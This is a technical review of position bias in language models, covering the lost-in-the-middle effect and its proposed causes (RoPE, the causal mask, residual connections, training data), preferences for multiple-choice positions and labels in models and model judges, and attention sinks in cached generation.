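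The effect can also be reduced without changing the positional encoding. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a model that uses RoPE, on synthetic questions whose answers lay in short passages scattered through prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle. Since changes to attention weights, RoPE and training data can each reduce the same failure, a successful fix does not identify the cause, as was also true of batch normalization and fact editing.

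The decay explanation is *refuted* as originally stated. Its proponents claimed that RoPE inherently makes attention decline with distance, but it does not do so for ordinary queries and keys. Re-scaling does not count as a successful test of the explanation, because it changes every rotation at once. It remains *unresolved* whether trained models have learned queries and keys that, combined with RoPE, favor nearby text. If this weaker claim is true, training is also part of the cause. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without RoPE and comparing their accuracy at each position. Barbero and colleagues trained such models, with two billion parameters each, but compared only how well they predicted text overall.

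## Lost in the middle: causal mask and residual connections against training data

Besides RoPE, researchers have proposed two other sources of the uneven attention that calibration corrects. Several theorists point to the causal mask and residual connections, which decoder-only models have whatever their positional encoding. They argue that these make a model favor the beginning and end of its prompt even before training. Other researchers think that models learn the preference from their training text, where the information they need tends to appear in certain places. Both groups have run careful experiments, but they have mostly measured different things.

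### How the mask favors the first token

Xinyi Wu and three colleagues worked out the effect of the mask in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In the first attention layer, a position collects information from earlier tokens. In the second, it collects from positions whose vectors already contain information from earlier tokens. The first token can therefore reach the last position by many routes, while the last token can only stay where it is at every layer.

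A small example shows the size of the effect. Take four tokens and two attention layers without residual connections, and let every position divide its attention equally among the tokens it may see. After the first layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, position 3 is a third of each of the first three tokens, and position 4 is a quarter of each of the four. In the second layer, the last position takes a quarter of each of these vectors. The share of token 1 in the result is

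¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48

The same calculation gives 13/48 for token 2, 7/48 for token 3 and 3/48 for token 4. No head in the example is biased toward early tokens, yet the first token has more than eight times the influence of the last.

Wu and colleagues prove that the imbalance grows with every added layer, even when attention depends on content. A softmax never produces a weight of zero, so at each layer every position puts some weight on the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself. As the number of layers increases, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't prevent it.

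With a distance penalty like ALiBi's, influence at finite depth peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back from the end, where m is the penalty per token and t is the depth. For t = 24 and m = 0.1, that is 228 tokens. The theory therefore predicts a preference for the start or a peak inside the prompt, but not the U-shaped curve seen in real models. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem.

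### What residual connections add

The theory had left out the residual connections. Suppose every layer in the four-token example keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention. The four tokens' influences on the last position then become about 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, in order, so both ends now have more influence than the middle.

The result depends heavily on how much weight attention gets. The table extends the same calculation to 24 layers.

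| Layers | Weight of attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual connections) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 1/2 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 1/20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

With half weights, the U-shaped profile disappears again in a network of realistic depth, and nearly everything goes to the first token. The U shape returns only if attention contributes little at each layer. Whether a real model has a U-shaped profile therefore depends partly on the size of that contribution, which has to be measured.

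Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, made that measurement. For each layer they compared the size of the old vectors, the attention output and the new vectors, and computed the weight of attention as

λ = (|new| + |attention| − |old|) / (2 · |new|)

If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds 2 in the same direction, λ is (12 + 2 − 10) / 24, or one sixth. They then multiplied the layers together, as in the example, to predict how much each input token influences the last position. Their theory ignores the feedforward blocks and normalization. For models with ALiBi, they also removed all content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. RoPE rotates vectors that carry content, which makes this impossible, so for RoPE models they used average contributions from real text.

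They tested the predictions on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three collections of text and prompts of 256 tokens. They measured each input token's actual influence by calculating how much a tiny change in its embedding affects the probability of the model's predicted next token. A prediction's error is the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move along the prompt to match the measurement, as a share of the prompt's length. The error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with fixed half weights and 0.09 with the measured weights. Measuring influence by deleting tokens one at a time gave nearly the same results.

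Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested their theory by multiplying every attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether the share of influence held by the first or last 26 tokens would rise or fall. Four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero, and most were smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, weakening attention was predicted to reduce the first 26 tokens' share by 1.21 percentage points, but reduced it by 0.74. These results are good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections helps shape influence in trained models.

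This is weaker evidence that the shape comes from the architecture, because the weights λ come from trained models and training may have set them. The mask and residual connections also don't guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the second token places 99% of its attention on itself and the third places 98% of its attention on the second. As a result, the second (middle) token receives 84% of the influence.

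### The U-shape in untrained networks

Borun Chowdhury avoided the problem of trained weights by studying networks that had learned nothing. The result is *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, which followed a month later, in March 2026. In an untrained network the queries and keys are random, so attention is roughly uniform on average, just as in the four-token example. Chowdhury derived the influence profile for a long prompt and any number of layers. With the mask alone, H layers give a token at fraction x of the prompt's length an influence density of

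(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For two layers, the density is 4.6 one hundredth of the way through the prompt, 0.7 in the middle and 0 at the end. In deep networks, the factorial makes the density in the middle almost zero, which Chowdhury calls a "factorial dead zone". For 24 layers the factorial is 23!, or about 26 sextillion, but in a real untrained network of that depth, the strongest influence was only about 100 times the weakest. Residual connections let tokens skip most of the layers, which greatly increases the middle's influence.

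The real network was Qwen2-0.5B, with random weights and prompts of 2,048 tokens. Its influence profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory, and so did its profiles with and without RoPE with each other. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so two curves that fall steadily from the first token to the next-to-last will score close to 1 even if one is much steeper. The distance between the theoretical and measured profiles is a stricter test, and it was only 0.02. The agreement with and without RoPE is expected from Barbero and colleagues' results on random queries and keys. Two sizes of GPT-2, which encodes position differently, also had the U-shape.

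The peak at the end of this profile is only one token wide. In the four-token example, the third token has the least influence and is right next to the one with the most. In the question-answering tests of 2023, the question came after the documents, so even the last document was some distance from the last token. The peak in an untrained network therefore can't explain why models answered better when the right document came last.

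In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the peak at the end of the prompt is much wider, covering the final 10 to 15%. Chowdhury reports that the U-shape survives training, based on 200 prompts from a question-answering dataset, and that the ratio between the strongest and weakest influence grows from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that training fails to overcome the architecture. But if training itself teaches models to favor recent text, one would also expect a deeper trough and a wider peak at the end. In a further experiment, the middle never caught up, but Chowdhury trained the network for only 100 steps, which is very short.

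All these measurements concern gradient influence, which is how much the output changes when an input vector changes slightly, averaged over ordinary text. A model might react weakly to most tokens in the middle of a prompt and still retrieve the one it needs to answer a question. Chowdhury acknowledges this in a statement of scope, claiming neither that influence directly measures retrieval accuracy nor that the bias is insurmountable. But the paper's conclusion calls lost in the middle "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers". The experiments support the statement of scope. Herasimchyk and colleagues are more consistent and leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work.

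### The conditions for a U-shape

In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (July 2026), Huan and Yuan trace sensitivity backward from the model's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, to each position in the input. They find that neither the mask nor the residual connections make a U-shape inevitable, and they state conditions that guarantee one.

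For the beginning of the prompt, the condition concerns cancellation. An early token affects many later positions, but the effects may point in opposite directions and cancel each other. Suppose that the combined effects never fall below some floor for tokens in the first tenth of the prompt, and never exceed some ceiling for tokens in the middle eight tenths. The number of later positions also counts, and it enters as the average of (1 − x)² over each region, which is 0.90 for the first tenth and 0.30 for the middle. This part of the influence is then larger at the beginning if

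floor × 0.90 > ceiling × 0.30

so the floor has to be at least about a third of the ceiling. Whether trained models meet this condition is something researchers would have to check model by model. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that violates it may still favor the beginning.

Residual connections give the end of the prompt an advantage only if the loss already depends more on the end, because they copy sensitivity from each output back to the input at the same position. The loss does depend more on the end when a benchmark scores only the answer after a complete prompt. During ordinary pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position and all of these predictions count equally, so residual connections give the end no advantage.

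Huan and Yuan tested their framework only in small simulations, with 48 positions and four numbers per vector. Their distinction is still useful because it separates the conditions a model is tested under from those it learns under.

The claim that the mask and residual connections make lost in the middle inevitable is *refuted*. In 2023, the smallest Llama 2 model lacked the U-shape seen in the larger ones, despite having the same mask and residual connections. It remains *unresolved* whether the architecture contributes substantially to the failure in deployed models. Herasimchyk and colleagues changed the strength of attention and measured influence, but nobody has yet repeated this and measured whether the models find the right document more often.

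### Training on chosen positions

Researchers who suspect that the training data causes the effect have usually measured accuracy, although in smaller or simpler models. Wu and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments alongside their proofs. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label, and then asked for the label of one item. When the right item was equally likely to be in each of the eight places, the networks favored the beginning, more strongly with more layers, and showed no U-shape. When it was always first or last, two-layer networks with a positional encoding developed a U-shape, but networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned only the preference for the first place. The mask thus produced the preference for the beginning by itself, while the preference for the end appeared only when the training data favored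 it.

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) borrowed their tasks from research on human memory, where people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the other, it had to repeat only the last n items, with n between 1 and 7. The second task therefore always required the final item, required the seventh from the end only when n was 7, and never required the first 57.

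Models trained on the first task began their answers at the start of the list, and models trained on the second favored its end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once showed a U-shaped accuracy curve when they repeated the whole list. A second set of experiments, in which models completed a sequence of symbols, gave similar results. The training data again spread the relevant symbols evenly, concentrated them near the end, or combined the two.

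When trained on the whole-list task alone, all three models had nearly perfect accuracy, so their preference for the beginning reflected where they started their answers rather than what they forgot. Llama stayed almost perfect even after training on both tasks, though it began some answers at the start of the list and others at the end. Its U-shape in the symbol task was also much smaller than GPT-2's. If a one-billion-parameter model barely shows the effect on lists of 64 words, it isn't obvious that the same mechanism operates in models a hundred times larger.

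The whole-list task favors no position but still produced a preference for the beginning, which also suggests that the architecture plays a role. Salvatore and colleagues gave the task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, strongly favored the beginning, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did not. Reading in order therefore seems to matter, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. Because the recurrent network shows the same preference, the many routes through stacked attention layers can't be the only explanation.

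### Reversing the bias in retrievers

The largest experiment to control answer position used dense retrievers. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that only one part answers. They kept a question only if three other models all clearly preferred the intended part. They then trained each of eight pretrained models four times, with the answers always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each part. Each of the 32 runs used about 41,000 examples, and only the answer position differed between runs of the same model.

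In all eight models, the bias followed the position of the answers in the training data. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, when trained on answers at the beginning of passages, scored 0.672 on a scale from 0 to 1 for answers within roughly the first 100 characters and 0.407 for answers far into the passage. When trained on answers at the end, it scored 0.415 and 0.702 respectively. After training on answers in the middle, it matched questions to documents best when the relevant passage was in the fifth of ten possible positions.

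Four of the eight models are decoders with a causal mask. The table gives their sensitivity to position, which is 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across positions. A model that does equally well at every position has a sensitivity of 0.

| Decoder | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
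| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama without positional encoding | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Across all the tests designed to detect position bias, balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87% compared with the worst of the one-sided runs. It did not do this by making the models uniformly bad, since it also gave the best average score for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

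These results are hard to reconcile with a bias set by the architecture. The mask and residual connections were the same in every run of a given decoder, yet the preferred position moved from the beginning to the middle to the end. TinyLlama learned to favor the end without a positional encoding, which Wu's small networks could not do. Yu and colleagues suggest it had other clues to position, such as padding and the use of the last token to represent the document.

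Standard benchmarks can hide the bias or even lead developers to pick the more biased model. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose evidence is mostly near the beginning of documents, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for the balanced ones.

This may not fully apply to the lost-in-the-middle effect, for two reasons. First, a retriever compresses a document before anyone asks a question, whereas a text generator can use the question to search its prompt. Second, Yu and colleagues changed only the final stage of training, and some of the models' earlier tendencies remained afterward, though mostly in weakened form.

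### Longer training on longer texts

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-A13B, a language model with 80 billion parameters, on another 200 billion tokens. Three quarters of this material was documents longer than 32,000 tokens. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park at different depths of a long text and asked the model about it. They measured how much probability the model assigned to the correct words, rather than only checking its answer.

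At first the model was least sure of the answer when the sentence containing it was between 30 and 80% of the way through a text of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training greatly reduced this weakness. Measuring the model's confidence was necessary because the ordinary score was close to its maximum after 20 billion training tokens, while confidence kept improving until about 150 billion.

This shows that a large model can lose much of its mid-prompt weakness while keeping its causal mask and residual connections, but not that the position of information in the training text was responsible. Liang and colleagues also raised RoPE's base from 500,000 to 2 million, which slows its rotations, and they trained no comparison model on short texts or with the old base. The earlier experiment with FILM-7B, which was trained on long prompts with answers scattered through them, tests the effect of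 position more directly, but it also changed the training task.

The data explanation is *refined*. Changing where useful information appeared in the training data changed the bias as predicted in small generators and in retrievers, including models with a causal mask. But in several experiments, a bias toward the beginning remained even when the useful information was evenly distributed. Nobody has rebalanced the pretraining text of a large generator to see whether the U-shape disappears.

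### Rivals or two stages?

The two explanations conflict only if each is presented as the main cause. Otherwise they could describe successive stages, with the architecture biasing the model before training and training then strengthening, weakening or reversing that bias. There is evidence that another initial bias persists through training. Li, Tong and Wang (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that untrained transformers strongly prefer certain output tokens, depending on their random starting weights. These preferences persist so reliably that they can be used to identify a trained model's starting weights, though that doesn't mean they have much effect on its behavior.

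Chowdhury proposes that the initial bias could perpetuate itself because the training signal that would teach a model to use a token in the middle has to travel back along the same weak paths as the token's influence, so the model learns to use the middle more slowly. This is plausible, but Huan and Yuan's point about the loss limits it. In pretraining, every position is at some moment the most recent one, so no place in the text is always at a disadvantage. A token is still at a disadvantage in predictions where it lies in the middle of the context.

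Controlled retraining could separate these possibilities. Wu and colleagues proved that when all tokens in a prompt can attend to each other, influence no longer collapses onto the first token, and every token keeps a share. Researchers could therefore train generators with this mask and with the usual causal mask, each on ordinary text and on text supplemented with questions about earlier passages. The answers to those questions would appear equally often at every distance. The table shows what each view predicts for the two most informative combinations.

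| Training run | If the architecture is the main cause | If the data are the main cause | If there are two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask, balanced text | The U-shape remains | Accuracy is even across positions | An early bias fades as training continues |
| Open mask, ordinary text | Accuracy is even, or at least the preference for the start disappears | The U-shape appears | The U-shape appears later or more weakly |

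Researchers would have to test accuracy repeatedly during training, because the third column differs from the second mainly in timing. They would also need to test models of several sizes, because the effect was weak in the one-billion-parameter Llama.

Two experiments that need less compute could come first. One is to run Tencent's continued training twice from the same starting point, with identical RoPE settings and documents of the same length, changing only the position of the useful information. The other, which needs no training, is to run the 20-document test on the models Herasimchyk and colleagues altered. They scaled the attention outputs to shift influence toward or away from the ends of a prompt, and the test would show whether accuracy shifts with influence.

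## Preference for answers by their place in a list

Position also matters in lists too short for a model to overlook items in the middle. A model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, or its verdict on which of two replies is better when the replies are swapped. Both failures distort research, because multiple-choice tests are a standard measure of ability and developers often use models to grade other models.

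### Telling place from label

The basic test is to ask the same question again with the options in a different order. This shows whether presentation matters, but not whether the model favors the place or the letter, because the first option is usually also labeled "A". *PageRecall* (2026) describes a typical case in which a system answering 50 four-option questions about research papers chose D 22 times, about twice as often as expected. D was also always the last option.

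To separate the two preferences, a researcher has to move the labels as well. The table shows an invented test with two equally good replies, X and Y.

| Layout | Choice of a judge that favors the first place | Choice of a judge that favors the label A |
|---|---|---|
| A: X, then B: Y | X | X |
| A: Y, then B: X | Y | Y |
| B: X, then A: Y | X | Y |
| B: Y, then A: X | Y | X |

The ordinary swap uses only the first two layouts, where the two judges behave identically. Real models may prefer both the first place and the label A. Suppose the first reply wins 70% of the time when its label is A and 60% when its label is B. If the two preferences add up, the first place adds 15 percentage points and the label A adds 5, since 50 + 15 + 5 = 70 and 50 + 15 − 5 = 60.

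### The case against the labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with the correct answers at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

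Earlier work had mostly attributed the preference to an answer's place in the list. Zheng and colleagues argued that the main cause is the label tokens, some of which get extra probability whatever the options say. To test this, they calculated a model's accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four results. A model with no preference would have a standard deviation near zero.

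The researchers first shuffled the labels, so that B could appear in any position. A preference for a position should then average out across the labels, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's spread on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. Next they removed the labels and had the models choose the text of an option, and the spread fell to 1.0. The table gives MMLU results for some of the models, and its last column shows a correction that keeps the labels.

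| Model | Spread with labels | Labels removed | Labels kept, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Removing the labels roughly halved the average spread across all 20 models. But it increased the spread in two Llama 2 models, and Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that preferences for labels and for places can partly cancel each other out.

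Removing the labels also changes how researchers determine a model's answer. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of single letters when the options were labeled and the length-adjusted probabilities of whole options when they weren't. Some of the reduction may come from this change. GPT-3.5-Turbo provides cleaner evidence because it wrote out its answer in both conditions. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that this line of research looked only at the first token of a model's answer, and argues that models trained to follow instructions are more robust when researchers read the text they write.

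The correction, PriDe, assumes that a label's observed probability is proportional to the model's prior preference for the label times its belief in the option's content. To estimate the prior, it rotates the options so that each stands once under each label. With four options,

prior(label) ∝ exp(average of log P(label) over the four rotations)

PriDe estimates the model's prior for each label on about 5% of the questions. It reorders the options so that every label carries every option once, which cancels the effect of their contents. On the remaining questions, it divides the model's probabilities by this prior. Suppose the prior is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10 on a new question. The ratios are 1, 0.5, 1.75 and 1, so the answer changes from A to C.

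PriDe reduced the spread in most models with about 15% more computation. But the reduction doesn't support the label explanation, because each label stays in its usual place during the rotations. The estimated prior therefore includes any preference for that place, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

Later tests suggest a larger role for position. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the four answer options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time when the options were labeled with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It chose the last option between 31% and 48% of the time, depending on the labels. Its avoidance of the first option therefore doesn't depend on the token "A", but it might still depend on the label's place in its series, since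 the first label in each series always marked the first option.

In more recent tests, removing labels has also not reliably corrected the preference. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, tried it on four models that process speech and text, using two versions of a benchmark. The imbalance in the models' choices grew in five of the eight comparisons, and accuracy fell in all eight. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the labels are left out.

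The label explanation is therefore *refined*. Labels accounted for much of the bias in many 2023 models, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause in language models generally.

### Hiding the order from the network

Model judges have a similar problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of two replies matters most when they are close in quality. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a grading rubric lists the possible scores can also matter. The effect is sometimes small. In 15,000 rankings of five replies reported in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the reply in each list position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position had no effect.

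Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, attribute position bias to the architecture. They argue by elimination that only the causal mask and the positional encoding can make a model sensitive to order. In their account, the mask biases the model toward distant text and RoPE biases it toward nearby text, although the general claim about RoPE rests on the decay argument that Barbero and colleagues rebutted.

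Their method, PINE, changes both the causal mask and the position numbering without retraining the model. It lets the two replies attend fully to each other but keeps the causal mask within each reply. It also renumbers positions so that, when a token in one reply attends to other tokens, that reply is treated as the last one in the prompt. With more than two segments, PINE orders the others by importance, with the most important nearest, using attention weights computed without positional encoding. None of these steps uses the original order, so if a layer's input doesn't depend on that order, its output doesn't either. The embeddings that enter the first layer don't depend on it, so no later layer's output does.

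Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is better. The table gives results in percent for five sizes of the chat model Qwen 1.5.

| Model size | Verdicts that change with the order | Accuracy, better reply first | Better reply second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 27.4 | 36.3 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| 4B | 39.2 | 29.5 | 76.6 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
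| 7B | 18.8 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| 72B | 17.0 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 110B | 14.9 | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.1 | 82.9 |

PINE's gains were larger on pairs that test reasoning, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved from 78.9% to 87.6%. Running time was about twice the usual for two replies and eight times the usual for 20 documents. With 20 documents, PINE was also 2 points less accurate than the unmodified model's average over positions.

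Only part of the improvement comes from removing the bias. Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders should also cancel the effect of order, but it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 69.0% on the reasoning pairs, compared with 73.4% for PINE. PINE may also help by letting each reply attend to the other.

The intervention shows that the mask and positional encoding are necessary for the bias, but not that they created it. A model that had learned from its training text to favor the first reply would also stop doing so under PINE, because it could no longer tell which reply came first.

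The table also contains evidence against the stronger claim that the architecture creates the preference. All five models have a causal mask and RoPE, but the two smallest strongly favor the second reply and the two largest favor the first. Training, size or both must affect which reply a model favors. Training text alone doesn't fully explain this either, since Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data.

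### The failure in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each MMLU question through all four places. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst place, with the models' thinking modes off. In the reasoning conditions, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The examples were five questions with their answers.

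| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that severe bias occurs mostly in models below 32 billion parameters and that models with long reasoning are nearly immune. The evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. Apart from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, size is a poor predictor of the gap in these results, and Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. English results can also understate the bias. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B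 had one of 29.5 points in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

The mask and positional encoding alone can't explain these differences. Neither changes when a user adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, yet adding it cut Qwen3-235B's gap from 12.1 points to 2.7. The theory of the causal mask, if anything, predicts a stronger pull toward the first token in deeper networks, and larger models are usually deeper. The shape of the bias also depends on the task. In multiple choice, the models Li and colleagues tested generally did best when the correct answer came first, but most showed a shallow U-shaped accuracy curve when they had to find a fact among 20 documents.

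The architecture may still contribute. A model that reasons first has written out an argument by the time it chooses a letter, so the order of the options may affect its choice less even if the network still weights them unevenly. A more capable model also guesses less often, so a preference has fewer chances to decide the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

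In Ovcharov's experiment, which hid the question from the models, Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct option 12% of the time when it was first and 65% when it was last. GPT-5.6 scored around 50% wherever the correct option was. A small gap between positions on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model has no preference.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is also *refined*. A model can't prefer answers by their place without the information about order that the mask and positional encoding carry, but these don't determine the preference's direction or size.

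### Looking for the preference inside the model

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the components that make GPT-2 often answer "A" regardless of the question. When the correct answer was not A, GPT-2 Large still chose A at least 97.6% of the time on each of five datasets. They traced much of this preference to a few neurons in late feedforward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In GPT-2 Large, one such vector mainly raises the scores of tokens beginning with "A", including "An" and "Aires". In GPT-2 Medium, a similar vector favors "a", "an" and "another". The preference for the label may therefore come partly from the letter's ordinary use as a word.

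Editing these vectors reduced the bias and raised accuracy, but none of the test questions had A as the correct answer, so the model could raise its accuracy just by avoiding A. On one dataset with only two options, a model that never answered A would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include questions whose answer is A and put the label A at other positions in the list. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that these components are the main cause of the bias in GPT-2 is *unresolved*.

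Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose an answer letter from a list of options. They trained probes on the activations just after the last option and just before the answer, then reassigned the labels without moving the options. The probes at the earlier point could still identify the selected option's place in the list but not its new label, while those just before the answer could identify the label but not the place. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and then look up its label, and their patching experiments support this.

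They were studying how models answer, not why models favor certain options, but their result suggests that a preference for a place could arise at the selection stage and a preference for a label at the lookup stage. This would explain why removing the labels helps some models and not others. Researchers could test it by patching each stage separately in a model with a strong bias and measuring which patch reduces the bias. Where the preference comes from is unresolved. Yu and colleagues' method for retrievers would test this directly, by training copies of a model on data that differ only in where the correct answers appear.

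## Attention sinks and the failures blamed on them

In most trained language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than its content warrants, whether it is a special marker that opens every text or just the first word. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They have blamed sinks for several failures, including models breaking down in very long conversations and neglecting text in the middle of a prompt.

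### When the first tokens leave the cache

While a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache grows with each token, and an obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this works until the first tokens leave the cache, when the predictions become much worse. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

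The meaning of those four tokens hardly matters, since replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. The model doesn't need the beginning of the book either, since recomputing all keys and values from the recent tokens alone also works, though it is slow. Recomputing presumably works because each recomputed stretch has its own first token.

The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books, by the number of initial tokens that stay in the cache.

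| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

The damage is far worse in Llama 2 and MPT than in Falcon and Pythia. MPT uses ALiBi and the other three use RoPE, so positional encoding doesn't explain the difference.

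Keeping four initial tokens in the cache let models of all four families run steadily over 4 million tokens. In one test, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered a continuous stream of science questions. On the easier set, it got 91.4% right with the initial tokens in the cache and 0.1% without them. It got 91.3% right when it saw each question separately. The method doesn't extend the model's memory, because the model can't use text that has left the cache.

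### Why an idle head needs a sink

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the requirement that a head's attention weights add up to 1. A head that matches brackets, for example, has none to match at most positions, but softmax still distributes its full weight among the available tokens.

Suppose the cache holds ten tokens, the first with a score of 5 and the other nine with scores of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token's weight is 148 / (148 + 9) = 0.94, and each of the others gets 0.006. If the first token's value vector is very short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the first token, each remaining weight rises to 1/9, or 0.11, which is more than 17 times as much, and the head adds the average of nine irrelevant vectors. In a large model this happens in many heads at once. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend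 to it.

A remedy that Evan Miller proposed in 2023 is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. With sⱼ for the score of token j, the weight becomes

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(sₗ))

If nine tokens all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 1/9, because it depends only on the differences between scores. With an extra 1 in the denominator, the nine weights together come to only 0.06 / 1.06, or about 6%, where 0.06 is the sum of the tokens' exponentials. The head can therefore give almost no weight to any of them. Adding the 1 is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros.

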